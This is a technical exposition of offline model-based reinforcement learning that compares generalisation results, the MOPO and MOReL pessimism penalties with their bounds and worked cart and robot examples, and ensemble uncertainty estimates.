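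Young and colleagues tested that hope on fixed datasets from a 3×3 maze, with the goal in one corner and walls that change between runs. Every dataset contained all transitions from the single-wall mazes. The test mazes had two walls, and the datasets differed in how much of these mazes they covered. One learner trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on the logged transitions. Two others trained DQN on rollouts from a learned model, one with one-step rollouts and the other with ten-step rollouts.

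| Two-wall transitions in the dataset | DQN on the log | DQN on 1-step rollouts | DQN on 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| those along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| those from the cell farthest from the goal | fails | fails | succeeds |
| none | fails | fails | fails |

The second row resembles the cart. In the bottom middle cell of one test maze, the dataset contains only the move to the right, which is correct. Moving right from that cell is worse than moving up in every single-wall maze, and DQN wrongly applies this to the test maze. The outcome of a move, however, depends only on the agent's position and whether there is a wall in the next cell. An ordinary feedforward network learned this with no special design and predicted the agent's position in the test mazes almost perfectly.

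The lower rows concern unseen states, which model-free methods never train on. A one-step rollout starts in a logged state and can end in a new one, but only longer rollouts also try actions from the new states. When the dataset had no two-wall states, no rollout could start in a test maze, so an accurate model was useless for training.

The same work also reports online experiments that count against models. In an open grid with a separate input for each position, nothing could transfer from one position to another, and the learned model fell further behind simple reuse of old transitions as the grid grew. In another environment, two kinds of learned model beat the true dynamics on some of the harder versions because their errors smoothed a sparse reward into a gradual one that was easier to follow. A model can therefore help for reasons unrelated to accurate generalisation.

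### Simple dynamics with complicated values

Theorists have also studied whether dynamics are simpler functions than values, and so easier for a network to fit. Dong and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 doubles the state and drops the integer part, which shifts every binary digit one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The reward is roughly the leading digit of the state. For each action, the graph of the dynamics has at most three straight pieces.

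If we ignore carries, the choice of action affects only digit $H$ of the next state, which earns reward once later shifts have brought it to the front. The best policy therefore reads digit $H+1$ of the current state and picks action 1 if it is 0. That digit alternates so often as the state moves from 0 to 1 that the optimal policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the optimal Q-function is a fractal. Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy earning 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces exponential in $H$.

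Optimal policies can also be much more complex than the dynamics in randomly generated environments. Of 1,000 random environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

These results support MOPO less than they seem to. MBPO and its descendants, including MOPO, use the model to train a policy network and a Q-network, which must represent the same complicated functions as in model-free learning. On one of the generated environments, MBPO failed to get near the optimal return. Only planning avoids this problem, because it searches over action sequences in the model each time it has to act. Looking three steps ahead and then relying on DQN's imperfect Q-function was enough. Dong and colleagues also examined realistic tasks, including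 a humanoid robot and a hand turning a cube, and found that a large network could represent the best known policy for each. The dynamics can also be harder to represent than the policy or Q-function, for instance when part of the state behaves in a complicated way that never affects the reward.

Later work makes the gap look more general. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a broad class of environments small circuits of constant depth can compute the transitions and rewards, while the optimal Q-function needs circuits of exponential size. They also measured how closely networks could fit each function on several MuJoCo robots, and the errors were consistently lower for the dynamics and the reward than for the optimal Q-function. This suggests a difference of degree on the robots where Dong and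 colleagues found no impossibility. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks the optimal policy as harder to represent than the model but easier than the optimal value function. None of this work concerns extrapolation from a log, where even a very simple model can be wrong, as the cart's linear model is at the wall.

Simple dynamics can reduce the amount of data needed as well as the network size. Sun and colleagues study environments whose state has many variables, each influenced by only a few others. For example, a state might have 20 variables with four possible values each. For one action at one time step, a variable's transition table has $4^2 = 16$ entries if one variable influences it and $4^{21}$, about 4.4 trillion, if all 20 do. Sun and colleagues prove that, for one family of such environments, a model-based algorithm needs a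 number of runs polynomial in the horizon $H$, while any model-free algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$.

That separation is exponential, but it depends on the definition of "model-free", which here means that the algorithm has access to a state only through the numbers that its candidate value functions or policies assign to it. With a richer set of candidates, the separation can disappear. The theorem also assumes that the model-based algorithm's candidates include the true environment, which can be a much stronger assumption than including the correct Q-function. Both algorithms collect their own data, so the theorem is about exploration and applies to a fixed dataset only by analogy.

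*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on learning from a fixed log using value functions. Even if the log covers every reachable state well and the learner only has to choose between two candidate Q-functions, one of which is correct for any given policy, the data needed for a near-optimal policy can grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. This happens because the log can also contain states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. The theorem implies that a learner needs either stricter coverage or some knowledge beyond the form of the values. The form of the dynamics could supply that knowledge, although the theorem does not prove that a model would do better.

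### Using the model for another task

A dynamics model can be reused when the task changes. If the engineers move the charger to position 8, they can change the reward rule and train a new policy in the same model. They can also retrain a model-free method on the log if they can compute the new reward for each logged transition, but relabelling the log this way does not add any behaviour that it lacks.

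*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a learned model could be reused without retraining. Its method, PLDM, fits a model to logs without rewards and has no policy network. At each step it searches for actions whose predicted outcomes come close to a goal. The paper compared PLDM with five model-free methods, including a goal-conditioned version of IQL. Every method could solve a single fixed maze layout, but when the training data came from random actions in as few as five layouts, only PLDM reliably reached goals in new ones. The paper also changed the task by flipping the sign of the planning objective, so that the agent fled from a pursuer instead of approaching a goal. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, the only model-free method in the comparison that could attempt this task.

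With plentiful good data, the model-free methods did better than PLDM instead. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, PLDM reached 79.6% of its goals and the model-free methods reached between 86% and 100%. When no logged run passed through the door, PLDM reached 34.4% and the IQL variant 22%, but HILP still reached every goal. HILP has no dynamics model, so this kind of generalisation evidently doesn't require one. It learns a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states. Planning also made PLDM about 100 times slower to run, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings from such simple navigation tasks apply to physical robots.

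### Jumping and turning

The best-known test of the generalisation argument on simulated robots is a pair of tasks that Yu and colleagues built for *MOPO*. They trained SAC online for a million steps to make a robot run forward, kept all the data recorded during training, and recomputed the rewards for a different task. They then gave every method the relabelled data.

In halfcheetah-jump, the original reward was forward speed, capped at 3, minus a small penalty for large actions. The new reward adds 15 times the robot's height above its starting position, so a rise of 0.2 earns as much reward as running at the capped speed. In ant-angle, a four-legged robot had learned to run straight ahead, and the new reward is its speed in a direction 30 degrees to one side. The table gives average returns and standard deviations on the new tasks, over six training runs for MOPO and three for the other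 methods.

| | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average logged run | −1022.6 | 866.7 |
| Best logged run | 1808.6 | 2311.9 |
| MOPO | 4016.6 ± 144 | 2530.9 ± 137 |
| MBPO | 2971.4 ± 1262 | 13.6 ± 66 |
| SAC | −3588.2 ± 1436 | −966.4 ± 778 |
| BEAR | 16.8 ± 60 | 1658.2 ± 16 |
| BRAC-p | 1069.9 ± 232 | 1806.7 ± 265 |
| BRAC-v | 871 ± 41 | 2333 ± 139 |

On the jumping task, MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, earned 2.2 times the return of the best logged run, and no model-free method came close to that run. Selecting or imitating whole runs from the log could not have produced such a policy. Zhai and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and found the same pattern, with MOPO scoring 4411.8 and TD3+BC scoring −4733.3.

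Ant-angle is much weaker evidence. MOPO's return is only 9% above the best logged run and 8% above BRAC-v's. Yu and colleagues write that model-free methods cannot outperform the best logged run, but BRAC-v is slightly above it in their own table. In *COMBO*, they later reported a score of 2473.4 for CQL, which is even closer to MOPO's. On the jumping task, CQL scored only 741.1. COMBO itself scored 5308.7 on jumping and 2776.9 on ant-angle. The geometry helps to explain the small gaps on ant-angle, because a robot that keeps running straight ahead, as it did in the logged data, still earns $\cos 30° \approx 87\%$ of its speed as reward.

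MOPO did worse at wider angles. Its return at 45 degrees was 2571.3, below the best logged run's 3168.7. At 60 degrees its return was 840.5, about the same as the average logged run, and at 90 degrees, where running straight ahead earns nothing, it was −503.2. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO cannot generalise when a task requires states completely outside the data.

MBPO's scores suggest that the learned model alone does not explain successful generalisation. On ant-angle, MBPO, which has no uncertainty penalty, earned 13.6, far less than the average logged run. It scored a respectable 2971.4 on halfcheetah-jump, but Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO without its penalty, which is essentially the same algorithm. That version averaged −980.8, with a standard deviation of 5,625. Success without the penalty seems to have depended heavily on chance differences between training runs.

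For these two tasks only, MOPO took uniformly random actions in its rollouts instead of the current policy's, because this worked better, perhaps by exploring more unfamiliar states. The rollouts lasted 5 steps for jumping and 25 for ant-angle. How well a policy generalises beyond the data therefore depends on which model-generated states it trains on, as well as on how accurately the model predicts them.

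Zhai and colleagues pursued this point with a harder jumping task, in which the data came from a random policy and the reward included an extra penalty for unhealthy states. MOPO's return was −1881.8, and they describe its policy as too conservative to run. Their own method, ORPO, trains a second policy with a bonus for uncertainty and uses it to generate rollouts. It then applies MOPO's kind of penalty to those rollouts before training the final policy on them. ORPO's return was 4867.9, but it also used a different algorithm for the final policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rollouts. The result still shows that a learned model could support a good policy on this task, even though MOPO did not find one.

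## Penalising reward by estimated model error: MOPO and MOReL

At the wall between positions 4 and 5, the cart's policy earned an imagined return of 0.9 from a lunge that is impossible in reality. This is model exploitation, and it happens only when the model's errors raise the predicted return. If the model had instead predicted a wall where there was none, the policy would have missed a route to the charger but collected no false reward. Training therefore favours actions whose returns the model overestimates.

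In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained a Hopper policy in a learned model without safeguards. Its return was 3,656 in the model but 2,810 in the simulator. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the return in the simulator could also drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

MOReL and MOPO appeared at almost the same time. Both leave the dynamics model unchanged and alter the reward the policy receives when it runs in the model. MOPO applies a penalty that grows with the estimated model error, while MOReL ends the rollout when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

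### From a wrong prediction to a wrong return

MOPO's derivation starts from an exact formula for the difference between imagined and real return. Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the model, with the same known reward function. $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true return, $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model, and $V^\pi$ its true value function. For each state and action, define

$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

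This is how much more the predicted next state is really worth than the actual one. The telescoping lemma then states that

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, G^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the states and actions are those that the policy visits inside the model.

The proof uses runs that begin in the model and switch to the real environment. Let $W_j$ be the expected return when the first $j$ transitions come from the model and the rest come from the real environment, so that $W_0 = J(\pi)$ and $W_\infty = \hat J(\pi)$. The only difference between $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ is the transition out of $(s_j, a_j)$, which comes from the real environment in $W_j$ and from the model in $W_{j+1}$. Earlier transitions follow the model in both cases, and later ones follow the true dynamics, so $W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}[G^\pi(s_j,a_j)]$. Summing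 these differences over $j$ cancels the intermediate terms and leaves $\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$.

We can check the lemma on the cart at the wall. The policy always moves left from position 5, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The model predicts that the cart reaches position 4, which has a true value of 1 because one more move reaches the charger. The cart actually stays at 5, which is worth 0. So $G = 1$ for the first move, and $G = 0$ for the second because the model predicts that move correctly. The lemma gives a difference of $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which equals the false return.

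The states in this sum come from the model, so an algorithm can generate any number of them. However, it cannot compute $G$, which contains the true value function. Yu and colleagues therefore replace $G$ with an upper bound that depends only on the distance between the two predictions.

### Two ways to measure the distance

One option is the total variation distance, $D_{TV}$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, every value lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and

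$$|G^\pi(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big)$$

Yu and colleagues state this for rewards of either sign, but with this definition of total variation the constant would then have to double.

The other option is the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Using it requires the value function to be Lipschitz, meaning that the value changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance between states. The bound is then $|G^\pi(s,a)| \le L_v\, W_1(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a))$.

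Either way, $|G|$ is at most a constant $c$ times a distance $d$. Yu and colleagues call a function $u(s,a)$ an admissible error estimator if it is never smaller than the distance, so $d(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)) \le u(s,a)$ for every state and action. Given such a function, MOPO trains the policy on the penalised reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c$$

Write $\tilde J(\pi)$ for the return in the model with this reward. By the telescoping lemma,

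$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r - \gamma G^\pi\big)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r - \lambda u\big)\Big] = \tilde J(\pi)$$

So the penalised return of any policy never exceeds its true return. This is conservatism as defined earlier, but applied to the whole return.

For the cart, $u$ must be 1 for the move from 5, because the model and the real dynamics each put all their probability on a different position. No value in this problem exceeds 1, so we can take $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. The penalised return is then $-0.9 + 0.9 = 0$, which equals the true return.

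Admissibility is a strict requirement, though. We cannot tell from the log whether the wall exists, so an estimator computed from it must give 1 to be admissible in both cases. The cart then gains nothing by heading for the charger, even when there is no wall.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)]$ be the total discounted error estimate that a policy $\pi$ meets inside the model. The main theorem of Yu and colleagues states that, for every policy $\pi$,

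$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

The proof is one chain of inequalities:

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model may undervalue the comparison policy by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

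If $\pi$ is the behaviour policy, the model should be fairly accurate wherever $\pi$ goes, because it was trained on those transitions. Then $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is small, and MOPO should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy, MOPO comes close to it only if the model is accurate along the optimal policy's path, which the log does not have to contain. If $u = 0$ everywhere, MOPO would recover the optimal policy exactly.

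The theorem also covers intermediate cases. Let $\pi^\delta$ be the best policy with $\epsilon_u(\pi) \le \delta$, where $\delta$ is an error budget. The theorem then guarantees a return of at least $J(\pi^\delta) - 2\lambda\delta$. A larger budget can admit better policies, but it also increases the penalty $2\lambda\delta$. The inequality holds for all budgets at once, so nobody has to choose $\delta$.

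### How large the theoretical penalty is

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $c = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$. A total variation error of 0.05 then reduces the reward by 4.95 per step, about five times the largest possible one-step reward.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step, and the model overlooks a 5% chance of falling at every step. Falling ends the run.

| | Return |
|---|---|
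| In the model | 100 |
| In reality | 16.8 |
| In the model, with MOPO's penalty | −395 |

The bound is correct but uninformative, because the return was already known not to be negative. It is loose because $\lambda$ is set as if every error could lose the full 100. A robot that keeps risking a fall can lose only 16.8, so a penalty of 0.83 per step would have been exact. Worse, if the model correctly predicts what happens when the robot deliberately falls, that action carries no penalty. Its return of about 0 is higher than −395, so the policy with the highest penalised return makes the robot fall over at once.

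The guarantee relative to the behaviour policy is just as demanding. It ensures that MOPO loses at most 10 points out of 100 only if $\epsilon_u$ is below about 0.05, which means an average error of about 1 in 2,000 per step.

Total variation causes a further problem with the Gaussian models that MOPO uses. MuJoCo's robots move deterministically, so the true distribution puts probability 1 on a single next state. A Gaussian gives any single state probability 0, so the total variation distance between the two is 1. This holds for every state and action, including those in the log, however narrow the Gaussian is. Every admissible estimator must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, and the smallest subtracts 99 from every reward, whether or not the model is accurate at that state and action. In a task where runs never end early, a constant penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies, so MOPO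 would behave as if it had no penalty.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) had already described this weakness of total variation distance in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They considered an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ and a model that uses $c_2$ instead. When the resulting distributions don't overlap, their total variation distance is 1 however close they are, while their Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also calls total variation too strong for continuous states and prefers Wasserstein distance.

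Yu and colleagues nevertheless preferred total variation unless something is known about the environment, because it needs only bounded rewards, while the Lipschitz condition is generally impossible to verify offline. For a legged robot, the constant $L_v$ could also be very large, since postures a centimetre apart may differ in whether the robot can recover. Engineers can therefore compute the constant for total variation, but that distance is useless here, and they don't know the constant for the more sensible distance.

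### MOPO as implemented

The working algorithm avoids the choice by using neither distance. It runs the MBPO loop with one change, which is that every imagined transition enters the buffer with the reward

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda \max_{i} \lVert \Sigma^i(s,a) \rVert_F$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\Sigma^i(s,a)$ is the spread of the Gaussian that network $i$ predicts. Yu and colleagues describe the penalty term as the largest standard deviation in the ensemble. They take the largest one to be cautious, although the average did equally well on halfcheetah-jump. SAC then trains on batches of 256 transitions, of which 5% come from the log and keep their recorded rewards.

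MOPO's $u$ comes from each network's own predicted spread, which in theory represents randomness in the environment. Later accounts often get this wrong. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style methods as typically measuring uncertainty by disagreement between the networks.

Using a standard deviation makes some sense because, for a one-dimensional Gaussian centred on the true next state, the Wasserstein distance to that state is about 0.8 standard deviations. But if a network predicts a narrow Gaussian in the wrong place, the distance is large and the standard deviation is small.

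Yu and colleagues tuned the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ for each D4RL dataset. They tried $\lambda$ and the rollout horizon at 1 and 5, and reported the combination with the best final performance. The reported $\lambda$ was 1 on eight of the twelve datasets and 5 on two. Other values (0.5 and 2) worked better on the remaining two. These values are not directly comparable with 99, because $u$ is now in the units of the state and reward instead of being a probability.

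Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator lacks theoretical guarantees and that the theoretical $\lambda$ may therefore be a poor choice. They advise a larger $\lambda$ if $u$ underestimates the true error and a smaller one if it overestimates it, but someone with only logged data cannot tell which applies. If $u$ is not admissible, the inequality $J(\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi)$ is no longer guaranteed, and neither is the theorem's conclusion, which depends on it. The policy can then exploit errors in the estimator as well as the model, by finding places where the model is too optimistic and $u$ is too small. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for the penalised reward, which SAC with neural networks and rollouts of one to five steps does not ensure.

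*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a provably correct penalty for anything outside the data would have to be on the order of the largest possible return. In the running example, that is about 100 per step, close to the 99 that total variation gives when the distance is 1.

MOPO's results are mixed, as one would expect from a useful heuristic without a guarantee. In a simulator of HIV treatment, its return was 13,485, twice the average of the logged runs (6,747) but below the best of them (15,986). On Hopper's medium-expert data it scored 23.7, while imitating the logged behaviour scored 111.9. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, removing the penalty left the average return unchanged at about 6,400 but raised the standard deviation across training runs from 35 to 429.

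The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ matters more when the policy can exploit the model's errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty, based on epistemic uncertainty, to the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Policies trained with $\lambda \le 0.5$ earned high imagined rewards by exploiting model errors, while those trained with $\lambda \ge 2$ were too cautious; $\lambda = 1$ worked. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces this setup and finds that the gap between imagined and simulated return shrinks as $\lambda$ rises. However, the stronger penalty also lowered the imagined task reward, so a small gap does not guarantee a good policy.

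### MOReL

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In its ideal form, a pair is known if the total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. A pair that the model predicts perfectly still counts as unknown without this guarantee, as with the cart's move from 5 when there is no wall.

Kidambi and colleagues then build a "pessimistic MDP". For known pairs, transitions follow the model and the reward is unchanged. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where the reward is $-\kappa$ at every step. Any planning or reinforcement learning method can train the policy in this MDP.

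Let $J_p(\pi)$ be the return in the pessimistic MDP, with rewards between $-R$ and $R$ and $\kappa = R$. If we leave out a term for errors in the distribution of starting states, the main theorem is

$$J(\pi) - E - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big] \;\le\; J_p(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) + E, \qquad E = \frac{2\gamma R\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\tau$ is the hitting time, the step at which the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. It is infinite if that never happens.

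The right-hand inequality limits exploitation, since a policy's pessimistic return can exceed its real return by at most $E$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, $E$ is $19{,}800\,\alpha$, so the model has to be very accurate on known pairs. Returns range from −100 to 100 in this case, and $E$ is 19.8 even when $\alpha$ is 0.001. When $\alpha$ is 0.05, $E$ is 990 and the bound is vacuous, like MOPO's. MOReL also shares MOPO's problem with Gaussian models. In a deterministic environment, a Gaussian model has a distance of 1 from the true dynamics everywhere, so every pair is unknown for any $\alpha$ below 1 and the ideal MOReL halts on its first move.

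The last term in the left-hand inequality is the loss due to caution, which depends on when the policy leaves the known region. The term is 181 if the optimal policy leaves at step 10, but only 1.3 if it leaves at step 500, because later rewards are heavily discounted. For the behaviour policy, the term vanishes once the log is large enough to make all its usual actions known, so MOReL should then do about as well as the old controllers or better. Kidambi and colleagues also construct a decision process in which no offline algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind, up to a logarithmic factor.

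The working version uses four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert$$

A pair is unknown if this disagreement exceeds a threshold, set at the average disagreement over the log plus a multiple of its standard deviation. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it stops and receives a large negative reward. Otherwise it can run for 400 or 500 steps, far longer than MOPO's one to five. Kidambi and colleagues tuned the multiple and the negative reward, and set their hyperparameters using rollouts in the real environment, so MOReL has the tuning problem too.

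They also varied the threshold on Hopper. The thresholds below are multiples of the largest disagreement in the log. In these runs, halting ended the rollout with no further penalty.

| Threshold | Return in the pessimistic model | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| none | 3,656 | 2,810 |

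The pessimistic return stays below the real one up to a threshold of 1, as it should in theory, and exceeds it at higher thresholds. The strictest threshold gives the worst policy, worse than the one trained without pessimism. Kidambi and colleagues explain that when episodes often end abruptly, the return changes in jumps, which makes the policy hard to optimise. This result comes from one robot and one kind of dataset, but it shows that a valid lower bound can still lead to a poor policy.

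Halting without a further penalty works here because Hopper's rewards are mostly positive, so ending an episode early already lowers the return. In a task where every step has a negative reward, training would favour policies that reach HALT unless the penalty for halting were larger than the total penalty for continuing.

### Crossing a short uncertain stretch

Suppose a robot can stay on a familiar slope and earn 0.5 per step forever, which is worth 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Or it can cross three steps of loose gravel, still earning 0.5 per step, and then earn 1 per step on the far side. On the gravel it falls with probability $q$ at each step, which ends the run, but the model predicts no falls. The total variation error is then exactly $q$ on the gravel and 0 elsewhere. Give both methods perfect knowledge of this error, with $\lambda = 99$ for MOPO, and $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1$ for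 MOReL. The value of crossing is as follows:

| $q$ | In reality | With MOPO's penalty | With MOReL's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 0.05 | 84.6 | 83.8 | −98.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.9 | 54.4 | −98.5 |
| 0.20 | 50.9 | 39.7 | −98.5 |

Crossing is worthwhile in every row. MOPO crosses in all but the last, where it loses only 0.9 by staying put. MOReL does not cross once $q$ exceeds $\alpha$, regardless of the reward on the far side. Yu and colleagues made the same general argument for a soft penalty, which lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. The theoretical $\lambda$, which was absurd for a robot at risk on every step, is nearly exact here for small $q$ because errors are few and each one puts almost the full 100 at stake.

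The example favours MOPO by giving it the true error. If the estimate were ten times too small, MOPO would value crossing at 84 when $q = 0.5$ and send the robot across, although crossing is really worth only about 13. MOReL would still classify every state-action pair the same way, because its threshold is computed from disagreements in the log, which would shrink by the same factor. A hard threshold needs an estimate that ranks pairs correctly around the cut-off, while a soft penalty also needs the right scale.

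Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replayed imagined Hopper runs in the simulator to measure the model's true error at each step. The median error rose with rollout length, but in individual runs the error came in spikes, after which the model's predictions often became accurate again. They suggest penalising individual transitions without stopping the rollout, which favours MOPO's approach, though they did not test such a hybrid of the two methods. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ends rollouts in a region judged unreliable, much as MOReL does, but without the negative reward.

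A soft penalty can also stop a policy from reaching high-reward states if the model's uncertainty keeps growing on the way to them. Zhai and colleagues built a toy task in which an agent moves around a square and earns more towards the upper right corner. All the data come from a diagonal strip through the middle, and the model's uncertainty grows with distance from it. MOPO's policy never reached the high-reward corner. The uncertain region has no familiar states on its far side, so the penalty increases all the way to the goal.

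The published scores don't show which form of pessimism is better. MOReL did better than MOPO on D4RL overall, but it also used a different policy optimiser and much longer rollouts. Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's code omits the HALT state described in its paper, uses a negative reward of a different size, and has an undocumented minimum rollout length of four steps. They conclude that MOReL may have done better because of its optimiser or its dynamics model, and may even have succeeded despite its form of pessimism.

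## What uncertainty estimates for a dynamics model measure

As a substitute for model error, MOPO uses the spread that each network predicts, while MOReL uses the disagreement between networks. At the same state and action, one of these can be large and the other close to zero, so they cannot both be good measures of how wrong the model is. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods use substitutes because the true dynamics are unknown, so nobody can measure the error directly.

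### Four quantities that come apart

Model error, epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and distance from the data are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse. Variations on the cart example show that each can be high while the other three are low.

If a faulty gearbox moves the cart one position to the right for both −1 and +1, a linear model cannot represent the cart's motion. Fitted to a log with a million examples of each of the three actions, the best linear model predicts a move of 2/3 of a position whatever the action, so it is wrong by 2/3 when the cart waits. Only the model error is high, because the motion is not random, the log covers every action, and another million transitions would produce the same fit.

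Now suppose the gearbox's direction, left or right, is random at every move, and a better model has learned the exact probabilities from a million trials. Aleatoric uncertainty is high because nobody can predict the next position. But the predicted distribution equals the true one, so the model's error is zero in MOPO's theory.

The working gearbox with a possible wall between positions 4 and 5 illustrates epistemic uncertainty. The log contains thousands of waits and rightward moves from position 5, so a leftward move is only one notch away from familiar actions. The model predicts that this move leads to position 4, which is exactly right if there is no wall, but the logged data don't rule one out.

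A cart at position 1,000 is far from the logged data if no logged run went past 10. But if the engineers know that the track is uniform, the rule $s' = s + a$ still holds there, and the prediction is both certain and correct. Epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on which dynamics someone considers possible. A linear model cannot represent a wall, so refitted copies of it would also agree at position 5, where they might all be wrong.

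Lu and colleagues found two of these mismatches in a replayed Hopper run. The model predicted the dynamics wrongly at one point where the states and actions closely resembled the logged data, and accurately at another where they were far from it. Stretches far from the logged data tended to follow spikes in error, presumably because a bad prediction puts the robot in an unfamiliar posture.

### Five estimates from one ensemble

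Let network $i$ of $N$ predict a Gaussian $P_i$ over the next state, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. For a state made of several numbers, both are vectors, and $\Sigma_i$ is the diagonal matrix of the standard deviations. Lu and colleagues compare five main ways of turning these outputs into one number:

| Estimate | Source | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | MOPO | $\max_i \lVert \Sigma_i \rVert_F$ |
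| Largest pairwise disagreement | MOReL | $\max_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$ |
| Ensemble standard deviation | deep ensembles | $\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i (\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2) - \bar\mu^2}$, with $\bar\mu = \tfrac1N\sum_i \mu_i$ |
| Variance of log-likelihood | LOMPO | $\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\log P_i(s' \mid s,a)\big]$, with $s'$ drawn from one network |
| Leave-one-out divergence | M2AC | $D_{KL}(P_i \,\Vert\, P_{-i})$, with $i$ chosen at random |

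Yu and colleagues wanted MOPO's estimate to cover both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They reasoned that an ensemble captures the epistemic part and that a learned variance recovers the aleatoric part if the model is well specified, so they took the maximum learned variance over the ensemble. But this penalty does not include the networks' predicted means, and it can stay small even when the networks predict very different next states.

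A penalty based on $\sigma_i$ works even on robots that move deterministically because maximum-likelihood training sets $\sigma_i$ to the typical size of a network's errors on similar training data. For the cart with the faulty gearbox, a linear model with a single standard deviation would set it to 0.47, although nothing is random. In a deterministic simulator, the "aleatoric" output therefore partly measures misfit. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with disagreement between the means, returns were about the same on two D4RL datasets but lower on halfcheetah-jump (3,577 against 4,017) and ant-angle (2,256 against 2,531). A penalty based on the model's true error, measured against the simulator, also gave a lower return on halfcheetah-jump (3,819) than the $\sigma_i$ penalty.

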